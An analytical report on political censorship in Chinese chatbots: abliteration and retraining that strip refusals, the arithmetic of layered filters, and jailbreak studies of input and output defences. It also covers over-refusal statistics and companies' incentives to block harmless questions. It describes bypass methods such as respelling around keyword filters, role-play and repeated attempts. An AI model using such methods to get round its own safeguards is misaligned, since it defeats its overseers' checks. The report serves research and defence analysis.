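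| Qwen model | Political questions refused, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion, without reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

The researchers did not try to remove every political refusal, because some of the political questions could be considered incitement to insurrection. In the largest model, the method removed most political refusals and left refusals of harmful requests intact. In the small models, which are the easiest to run at home, it also removed many of the refusals that protect against fraud and other crimes. The researchers suspect that small models represent all refusals in a similar way, which makes it hard to remove one kind without the others. The method also lowered the largest model's score on engineering questions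 from 77% to 68%. The study did not check whether the new political answers were accurate.

General honesty training can also weaken a model's political censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed 26% of the relevant facts over ten answers to each question. After training on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, it revealed 73%. The training data didn't contain the facts, so the model must already have learned them.

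Even training on ordinary chat examples made the model's answers more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model's answers less truthful. A business that retrains a Chinese model for customer service could therefore weaken or strengthen the model's political restrictions without intending to. None of the methods in the study removed every false statement.

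Many people skip this work and download a model that someone else has already "uncensored". One common technique, abliteration, finds the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to refusing and permanently removes it from the parameters. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that this removes refusals but leaves a bias about Taiwan that depends on whether the question is in simplified or traditional Chinese characters. One would expect this if the bias appears in the content of the answers, because a scripted answer is not a refusal and may not depend on the same direction.

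The bias can be large. The paper cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which the unmodified Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions when they were in traditional characters, but only one when they were in simplified characters. A user in Taiwan who tests an "uncensored" model in traditional characters could easily conclude that the bias is gone.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's trained censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of the model's behaviour, and the tests support that description. Refusals are fairly easy to remove, but the edited model may still repeat official claims in some languages, and it may get facts wrong even if it answers every question.

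### Fast updates or wider reach

One advantage of filters is that a company can change them quickly. If a scandal breaks in the morning, the company can add a name to its keyword list and block it for every user of its service within hours. It can correct over-blocking just as quickly. But the change doesn't affect anyone who uses the model elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* says that filters bind "only the provider's own service", while restrictions in the model's parameters are in every copy.

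Trained restrictions can reach people who have never used a Chinese chatbot and may not know that the product they are using runs on a Chinese model. This happens because many businesses use the model unchanged. Retraining costs money, and according to China Media Project, no regulatory standards specify how companies should do it or whether they have to. A company whose customers rarely ask about Taiwan therefore has little reason to pay for it. Its users get the official answer with no filter to interrupt it, so they don't see text vanish and may not realize that anything is missing.

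The developer can't correct those restrictions in copies that people have already downloaded. When DeepSeek released its stricter update of R1 in May 2025, anyone who had downloaded the January version could keep it, and DeepSeek could not have recalled it even if the authorities had asked.

A downloaded model that wasn't trained to avoid a recent scandal usually doesn't know about it either, so the missing training matters mainly when someone connects the model to a web search or gives it a news article. No search filter removes the page, and R1's training didn't stop it from summarising censored articles.

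The biggest difference in robustness between hosted and downloadable models is who has to bypass the restrictions. On a hosted service, each user has to find a way to disguise their request, and the company can block that method for everyone the next day. With a downloadable model, one skilled team can remove most of the restrictions and publish the result, which others can then use without knowing how to write a jailbreak. The page for R1 1776, one such model, showed 57,030 downloads in a single month.

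## Whether the layers add up

A company that uses both filters and trained refusals can hope that one will catch what the other misses. How much the combination helps depends on how often the same disguised request gets past both, and on how many times a user is willing to try.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a disguised request gets past a service's filter 10% of the time and past the model's trained refusals 25% of the time. If success against one has no bearing on success against the other, the request gets past both in 10% × 25% = 2.5% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is then

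1 − (1 − 0.025)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.80

The table shows the chance of at least one success for users who try more or less often.

| Attempts | Trained refusals only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 80% |

Adding the filter to the refusals lowers a user's chance of success from 44% to 5% if they try twice, but only from nearly 100% to 80% if they try 64 times.

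An inconsistent third layer changes the result less. DeepSeek's output filter blocked some questions only part of the time, and among questions it blocked at least once, it did so in about two of five runs on average. If such a filter lets 60% of the remaining answers through, the success rate per attempt falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is still 62%.

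All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. The general rule is

P(past both) = P(past the filter) × P(past the refusals, given that the request got past the filter)

Suppose that, of 100 ways of disguising a request, 10 get past the filter and 25 get past the refusals. How well the two layers work together depends on how many get past both.

| Disguises that defeat both layers, of 100 | Success per attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
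|---|---|---|
| 10 (every disguise that beats the filter also beats the refusals) | 10% | 99.9% |
| 2.5 on average (independent layers) | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1 (beating one layer makes beating the other less likely) | 1% | 47% |
| 0 (no disguise beats both) | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the trained refusals add nothing to the filter. This could happen if a company had neglected the same language in both its keyword list and its refusal training, so that switching to it defeated both. The lower rows cover disguises that help against one layer but hurt against the other. A heavily encoded question may get past a keyword filter, but the model may misinterpret it. An elaborate role-play may get the model to answer, but it may also produce more suspicious text for a filter to match.

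The 80% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. A success rate of 2.5% could instead mean that one question in 40 always gets through and the other 39 never do. In that case, trying a question 64 times is no better than trying it once. But a user who finds a disguise that defeats both layers can keep using it until the company notices, so the average success rate over all disguises understates what that user can do.

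### DeepSeek's test with and without its filter

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek compared its V3 and R1 models with and without its risk control system, an outside filter that combines the keyword check with a subsequent review by V3. The company tested each setup on plain questions and on the same questions joined to ready-made jailbreak instructions. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection, which could come from either the model or the filter.

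| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

The jailbreaks worked very well on R1 without the filter, but with the filter on, they lowered the rate of unsafe answers. R1's rate fell from 8.5% for plain questions to 4.3% for disguised ones, and V3's also fell.

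On plain questions, the filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to about 34% of the unfiltered rate. If it had worked equally well on jailbroken answers, their unsafe rate would have fallen from 85.9% to about 29%, but it fell to 4.3%. The jailbreaks that drew more unsafe answers from the model therefore also made the filter more likely to catch those answers, as the lower rows of the second table show. DeepSeek doesn't explain why. The most likely reasons are that the jailbreak instructions contained words on the keyword list and that V3's review instructions include warnings about these tricks.

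The protection came almost entirely from rejections. With the filter on, R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak requests and gave a safe, relevant answer to only 8.4%. DeepSeek says it prefers safe answers to rejections, because a safe answer can explain the risk. On plain questions, the filter raised R1's rejections by 21.7 percentage points but cut its unsafe answers by only 16.7 points. If R1 wrote similar answers in both runs, at least five points of the increase in rejections replaced answers GPT-4o would have rated safe.

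The filter still helped when questions were translated. DeepSeek put plain questions to its models in 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. With the filter on, R1's average score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% of the maximum, and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%.

These results are of little use for judging political content. The 40 national security questions, the closest to political speech, have no separate published score. They belong to a group of 11 categories on crime, where the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 28.9% to 6.6% and raised rejections from 8.6% to 39.1%. That leaves about 29 unsafe answers out of 440, and anywhere from none to all of them could be answers to the national security questions.

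The scoring is a bigger problem. GPT-4o judged whether answers met ethical and safety standards. It would presumably rate an accurate account of the 1989 massacre as safe, and might rate a scripted answer as safe too. The table therefore can't show how often users get forbidden political content or how often the filter stops them.

The test shows that a filter can catch most ready-made jailbreaks that defeat the model behind it, and there is no obvious reason this would not hold for politics. But DeepSeek does not mention respelled questions, which can avoid the keyword check that triggers the review.

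### Do real layers fail together?

The best evidence on political filters comes from Ablove and colleagues, who bypassed the output filters and found that 36% of their final prompts contained a term that the input filter also blocked. The two filters evidently block some of the same terms. Of the 30 questions that output filters blocked most consistently, another company's input filter also blocked six.

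The 36% is a share of prompts, not of words or failures, so it doesn't measure how often the filters fail together. Experts also chose the words. The figure would probably have been higher if the lists had been identical, although some prompts asked for misspellings throughout and may not have named any forbidden words.

When the input and output filters share vocabulary, they become redundant, because a spelling missing from one list is probably missing from the other. But the overlap also makes the output filter harder to bypass, because users can't openly name the words they want replaced without setting off the input filter.

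Web search also links the layers. Kimi gave an unblocked answer in 67% of chats after completing a search and in 91% when it did not search. For DeepSeek, the figures were 22% and 88%. A search exposes the chat to the search filter, and the pages it finds may also put forbidden words into the answer. Switching search off could therefore weaken two layers at once. However, the chatbots chose when to search, so the questions in the two groups differed. Qwen also showed the opposite pattern, with 95% unblocked after a search and 80% without one.

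The model's training and the output filter are also linked. A role-play that gets the model to answer frankly makes an output block more likely, because a frank answer contains more words on the filter's blocklist than a scripted one. But an instruction to answer in altered spelling may weaken both layers at once.

### What tests of layered safeguards have found

Studies of other kinds of harmful content have measured combinations of defences more carefully. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences. Two filter models checking the question cut attack success by 82.3% on average, and two checking the answer cut it by 83.7%. Together they cut it by 94.6%.

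If the two stages had failed independently, about 2.9% of the original attack success would have remained (17.7% × 16.3%). The actual figure was 5.4%, nearly twice as much. This suggests that the stages often miss the same attacks, but that the second stage still removes about two thirds of what the first one misses. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over five attacks and two models.

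Luo and Han allowed several attempts per request, but they chose attacks that had worked against unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests persistent attacks on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful requests. In the first test, each request came from a fixed list. In the second, another AI model wrote up to ten versions of each request.

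The layered defence marks the user's text as data to process, not instructions to follow, and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the same model checks in a separate conversation whether the answer is harmful.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed list | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed list | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
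| Marking the user's text only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every column, though its advantage over the reminder alone on Llama after ten attempts could be due to chance. On Qwen, it cut the success rate by nearly three quarters for a single attempt but by only about 40% for ten attempts. As expected from the arithmetic, layers help most against people who don't persist.

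But persistence helped less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. With a 9.7% success rate per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time, and with a 4.0% rate, 34% of the time. The measured rates were 45.0% and 11.7%. Some requests evidently stayed difficult however the attacker worded them, so the 80% in the opening example is probably too high for a typical question, even if 2.5% is the right average for a single attempt.

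Most of the benefit came from checking the answer. On Qwen's fixed list, adding the reminder to the marking reduced attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%, while the answer check reduced it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the reminder's small effect to a weakness it shares with the marking, since both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. They report that 73% of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. About 60% would have done so even if the two defences were independent, because 60.3% of all the requests got past the reminder.

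A layer that runs only when an earlier check finds something can't make up for what that check misses. An earlier version of the defence had this flaw, which was similar to the one in DeepSeek's system. To spare harmless requests, it used a classifier to decide which requests to mark and paraphrase. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. On Qwen, this version let through 26.3% of attacks, compared with 20.3% when every request was marked.

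Combining a safety-trained model with a separate classifier doesn't guarantee a strong defence. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that two widely used filters helped somewhat, but an automated attack that rewrites its requests still succeeded more than half the time.

### What a bypassed layer still adds

Even a layer that eventually fails takes up the user's time. In the example with two layers, a user who makes one attempt a minute needs 40 minutes on average, compared with ten for the filter alone and four for the refusals alone. A program can make the same 40 attempts quickly, but a company can detect and suspend an account that sends dozens of similar requests.

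Telling users less about why an attempt failed may not slow them down much. In a test by Bayoumi and colleagues, trying many versions of a request mattered more than learning from each failure. They repeated their attack on 100 requests to Qwen without showing the attacker any of the model's replies. The attack succeeded against the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when the attacker could read the replies, a difference small enough to be chance.

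Jailbreaks that users share may also fail on another company's chatbot or on the next model. Of the attacks that defeated a protected Qwen model, only 7% worked when researchers tried them once on Llama behind the same defence. This was one test with two small models, though, and FAR.AI successfully reused a DeepSeek jailbreak on a newer model.

Layers can also make the answer worse. A user who has to disguise the question for the input filter, add a role-play for the model and ask for altered spelling to avoid the output filter gives the model three extra tasks. Cunningham and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy when they disguised science questions. A similar loss could ruin a long historical account or a detailed comparison of sources, though it matters less for a short political fact. Garbled text also takes longer to read and is harder to quote or pass on.

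### What layering costs

Over-blocking accumulates across layers, as protection does. If three layers each independently block 2% of permitted questions, the service blocks 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of them. If all three block the same questions, it blocks only 2%. Layers that make different mistakes stop more jailbreaks, but they also block more permitted questions unless each one is very accurate.

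On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence raised wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals because they ask far fewer borderline questions. But a political chatbot in China gets such questions whenever someone asks about a permitted part of a sensitive subject.

The answer check provided most of the extra protection but caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrongful refusals and four of Llama's 64. The instructions added to the prompt caused the rest. A company could therefore get more protection for fewer wrongful refusals by improving its answer check than by adding more warnings to the prompt. The check would have to judge meaning, because keyword filters like those on Chinese services can delete a harmless answer that names Xi Jinping.

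In Luo and Han's tests, filtering both the question and the answer added about half a second to each response and lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 7.8%, as rated by an AI judge. Adding a safety reminder and a third filter, applied to the answer, cut successful attacks to 2.6% of their original rate, but this version added 2.2 seconds and lowered quality by 9.2%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, quality fell by at most 2.5%, and one combination improved it slightly. But both combinations refused 7% to 8% of the borderline harmless prompts, none of which would have been blocked without the filters.

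China's security standard gives companies a reason to accept over-blocking by filters. Its 5% limit on wrongful refusals appears to apply to the model, so questions that a separate filter blocks may not count. A company can train a fairly open model that passes the test and then add a strict filter. Customers then get fewer answers, which hurts the company only if they leave for a less restrictive service.

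### The case for layering and the case against it

Layering works best when the layers examine different things. The strongest example is the final version of Cunningham and colleagues' weapons filter, which combines a probe with a separate classifier and allowed only one serious jailbreak. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

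The system also adds the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. An exchange that one scores as only slightly suspicious can still be blocked if the other scores it as very suspicious. By contrast, when each filter in a chain makes only a pass-or-block decision, a request that narrowly passes every filter gets through.

If Chinese services had layers like these, a disguise that beat one layer would usually fail against the next, removing any one layer would make jailbreaks much more successful, and repeated attempts would help little. DeepSeek's results on ready-made jailbreaks fit the first two predictions. The instructions that defeated R1 made the filter more effective, and removing the filter raised the share of unsafe answers from 4.3% to 85.9%. The test didn't cover repeated attempts.

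The case against layering is that the layers can share the same gaps, because one company interprets the vague rules, chooses the keywords and selects the training questions. Its reviewing model may even share a base with the model it checks, as V3 does with R1. Every layer would then miss a new code word or a scandal that nobody anticipated. A user also needs to find only one combination of disguises that works, and can then reuse it.

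This view predicts that questions that get past one layer will tend to get past the others, that new expressions will pass all of them until someone updates the lists, and that determined users will nearly always succeed. Every filter block that Ablove and colleagues studied was evaded, and the automated search in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' English refusals within 64 attempts. Both results support the last prediction, but neither shows that the layers failed together. Ablove and colleagues did not test trained refusals systematically, and the 74.5% figure covers filter blocks as well as refusals.

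A better test would put the same disguised political questions to an open-weight model running alone and to a hosted service using the same version of that model. The model alone would show which disguises get past the training, and the hosted service would show how many of those also get past the filters. If the filters stopped a much larger share of the disguises that got past the training than of disguises in general, the layers would be making up for each other's weaknesses. A much smaller share would mean that the layers tend to fail on the same questions.

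## What the state gains from rules that can be bypassed

Filters and trained refusals stop many people who try once but far fewer who keep trying. That may be enough for the state if most people don't keep trying. In *Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018) argues that censorship people can get around does a government little harm.

### Censorship as a cost

Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening people with punishment. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach. Flooding means putting out so much other material that people never look for the original. To read a website that China's national firewall blocks, for example, a person has to get past friction by finding a VPN (a service that carries traffic past the firewall), paying for it, and perhaps reading instructions in a foreign language. Most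 people have plenty else to read, so even a small obstacle leads them to read something else.

The best evidence is a 2015 survey of city residents in China. About 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of all respondents had ever bypassed it, or about one in six of the roughly 31% who knew it was possible. The others mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how, or that they had no reason to. Few mentioned fear, though people who were afraid might not have told an interviewer.

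Friction works less well when people notice it. Roberts compared pairs of social media users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who ran into a simulated block page were more likely to keep trying to read about the topic. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts says that friction and flooding redirect people "without making it obvious that they are affected by censorship".

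### How much friction a chatbot adds

Rewording a question takes less effort than setting up a VPN. It needs no money or software, and a second attempt takes seconds. Chatbot rules should therefore stop fewer people than the firewall does, provided those people know that something is missing. The share of users who end up with the withheld content is

P(notice) × P(try, given that they notice) × P(succeed, given that they try)

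A bypass that works half the time can still leave 99% of users with only the official version, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask a forbidden question, and half of those who attempt a bypass succeed. If the chatbot openly refuses, everyone notices the censorship, and if a fifth of them try a bypass, 100 get a real answer. If the chatbot gives a scripted answer, perhaps one person in ten notices, and if a fifth of those try a bypass, only 10 get a real answer.

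On this reasoning, DeepSeek's vanishing answers are about the worst design for the state, because they make the censorship obvious. Scripted answers and Baidu-Chat's shortened answers are much better for the state. A scripted answer also resembles flooding, since the user gets the official account without effort and has to work for any other. However, Roberts's experiments concerned posts and web pages, and people may react less strongly to a chatbot's refusal because they are used to chatbots refusing things for many reasons.

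There is no good count of the people who try to bypass a chatbot's political rules. The companies could estimate it from their own records but have little reason to publish the result. R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1, has 57,030 monthly downloads, which gives a sense of scale. Ablove and colleagues cite more than 600 million users of language models in mainland China in 2024. Even if every download had gone to a different person there, which is very unlikely, that would be about one user in 10,500. The comparison leaves out everyone who uses an uncensored model on another company's server or rewords a question.

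### Private answers and collective action

How much a successful bypass harms the state depends on what the censorship is for. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested two theories. One is that censors remove criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies. The other is that they remove posts that could help people act together outside the government's control, whether those posts criticize or praise the government.

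The researchers downloaded about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and checked later which ones had disappeared. They found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. For each burst, they calculated the "censorship magnitude", the percentage of posts censored during the burst minus the percentage censored on the same topic at other times.

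The average was 27 percentage points for events with the potential for collective action, such as protests, compared with −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in one Chinese province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors removed many of the posts about it. They also removed local posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. The main exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, both of which were also heavily censored.

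The study measured what censors removed after publication, mostly by hand. It didn't measure keyword filtering or self-censorship. Scholars also disagree about the explanation. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with the view that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

If King and colleagues are right, a private answer from a chatbot does little damage to the state. A user who gets a frank account of 1989 learns what happened, but not how many other people know or care about it. People deciding whether to join a risky protest need to know what others are likely to do, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* explains. To spread the answer, the user has to post it on a platform, where filters and human reviewers can remove it.

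A bypass would matter more if it produced a petition plan or a leaflet, because the user intends those for other people. The Chinese models in that study refused requests to organise people more often than requests to write alone. Gazzetta's report that DeepSeek would discuss strikes but not lasting movements is consistent with this, although its test couldn't separate the effects of meaning and wording.

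If the state mainly wants to protect its legitimacy, even private answers are harmful, because each one may change what somebody thinks of the Party. The content rules seem to fit this broader aim, since they forbid harming the nation's image however small the audience, and Chinese models refuse much criticism that involves no organising. But the assessment rules put more weight on mobilisation. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required a security assessment before a company offered any generative AI service to the public. The final version required one only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

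The state may also lose useful information when chatbots refuse criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that authoritarian governments tolerate some complaints because they reveal local corruption and failed policies. A refusal stops the user from getting help with such a complaint, but the company still receives the question, so the information isn't necessarily lost.

### Identity checks, logs and action against users

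Users of Chinese chatbots often can't try bypasses anonymously. Ablove and colleagues found that opening an account commonly requires a code sent by text message, and that some services accept only mainland Chinese phone numbers, which are linked to the holder's identity card.

The services also collect data that could connect a blocked question with an account. Doubao's persistent connection to servers in China carried a conversation identifier, the user's country and IP address, and the pop-up warnings that accompany a block. Qwen sent user and session identifiers to a monitoring service that Alibaba runs in China. Baidu-Chat included the full text of the question in requests to a server that checks whether the user is human. Many websites collect similar data for ordinary reasons, so this isn't evidence that anyone reads the questions or passes them to the police.

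The law does require companies to act against some users. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures (AGORA's English text), a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must take steps such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. The provider must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Article 11 forbids providers from illegally keeping records that identify users, but it presumably allows the records that Article 14 requires. The Interim Measures don't specify whether asking a forbidden question counts as an illegal activity.

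Suspending accounts could do more to stop repeated attempts than adding another filter. A user with a 2.5% chance per attempt, as in the example of two independent layers, has an 80% chance of succeeding within 64 attempts. If the service suspended the account after five failures, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The user could open another account, but might need another phone number. Suspension works only if the company recognises the failures as attempts to bypass the rules, and it may not notice a strangely worded question that draws a scripted answer.

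The enforcement cases that state media publicised in 2026 concern people who published material. In August, Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) described 14 police cases, several of them involving AI. In one, a man used AI to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on the video platform Douyin. Most of the people received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. In July, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported a court ruling on users' responsibility for AI-generated content.

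None of the police cases involved a private question to a chatbot. This fits Roberts's finding that the state uses fear mainly against people with a wide reach, such as journalists, activists and entertainers, while ordinary people face little risk for reading restricted material. But the police might not publicise a case about a private chat, and users who know their account can be traced to their identity card may be cautious anyway.

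### Penalties for companies

Under Article 21 of the measures, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Ablove and colleagues mention two AI sites that the authorities reportedly ordered to stop operating in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements.

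The internet regulator, the CAC, has since acted on a much larger scale. In April 2026, it began a campaign against AI misuse, and it listed inadequate content filters among the violations. According to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026), the CAC removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and acted against more than 26,000 accounts in the first phase. Alibaba responded by improving its keyword blocking, among other things.

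Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities had dealt with a further 2,400 websites and apps by early September, apparently in the second phase. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training data and output. The second phase officially targeted false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The published totals don't show how many companies the CAC penalised for weak filters, or whether any case concerned political answers. The regulator's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in September was about user data, according to Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026).

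### Why companies block too much and test too little

A company that withholds a harmless answer annoys a customer, but one that delivers a forbidden answer may lose its licence to operate. Let *C* be the cost of a wrongful block, *L* the cost of a forbidden answer that gets through, and *p* the probability that a given answer is forbidden. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

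p > C / (C + L)

If letting a forbidden answer through hurts a company 99 times as much as blocking a permitted one, the company should block any answer with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden, even one that is 98% likely to be fine. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* offers it as one possible reason why Chinese models refuse harmless criticism. The study can't separate it from other causes, such as safety training that also affects political answers.

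Companies sometimes withdraw a whole product. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had pulled their AI companion apps after a new rule took effect in July. They can't easily block all political discussion in the same way, because the security standard also limits wrongful refusals.

The calculation changes for disguised questions, because the regulator can only punish a leak it learns about. If the probability of it finding out is *d*, the expected cost of a forbidden answer is *d* × *L*. For a plain question about Tiananmen Square, *d* is high, since any inspector can type it in. For an odd spelling that one user invented in a private chat, *d* is close to zero. The official tests widen this gap because they don't require disguised questions. A company that wants approval will therefore spend first on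 plain questions, and may gain little from spending more.

The law itself makes providers responsible under Article 9, with no exception for answers that a user obtained by trickery. The 2026 campaign may also have increased the risk for companies. According to Xinhua, the Beijing authorities told platforms to upgrade their review systems to detect new variants of banned material. That instruction covered online platforms in general, but a regulator that looks for variants on social media could start looking for them in chatbots.

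### Whether the friction will last

Roberts's theory depends on bypasses remaining inconvenient, but each one becomes easier for the next user when people share disguised prompts, automate the search for new ones, and download uncensored models. Screenshots of successful bypasses also embarrass the company, and thousands of people learn from them that the chatbot was withholding something.

But publicity also helps the company, because it can't block a bypass it has never seen. A bypass that spreads widely enough to matter politically will probably reach the company's staff too. People in China who share one on a domestic platform also have to get past that platform's censors.

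Easier bypasses also can't help people who don't want to use them. Automation and sharing address two of the obstacles that people named in the 2015 survey, inconvenience and not knowing how. Scripted answers preserve the third, lack of interest, because a user who already has a fluent and confident reply sees no reason to look for another.

That can change quickly in a crisis. Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes how VPN downloads rose after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, as ordinary people tried to get their entertainment back. Once past the firewall, these new users went from looking at pictures of pop stars to visiting banned political websites. Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel of friction".

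Foreign chatbots could have a similar effect without a crisis. American companies don't offer their leading models in China, so some people there use relay services, which pass on their requests and hide where they come from. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security warned software developers in June 2026 that these services could leak or sell their data. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives a much lower figure in its summary than in its title, just over 10,800 relays, and neither number shows how many people use them. Most of the developers presumably want help with code. But a developer who has already paid for a relay can ask an American model about 1989 with no extra effort, and without a jailbreak to get past a Chinese company's filters.
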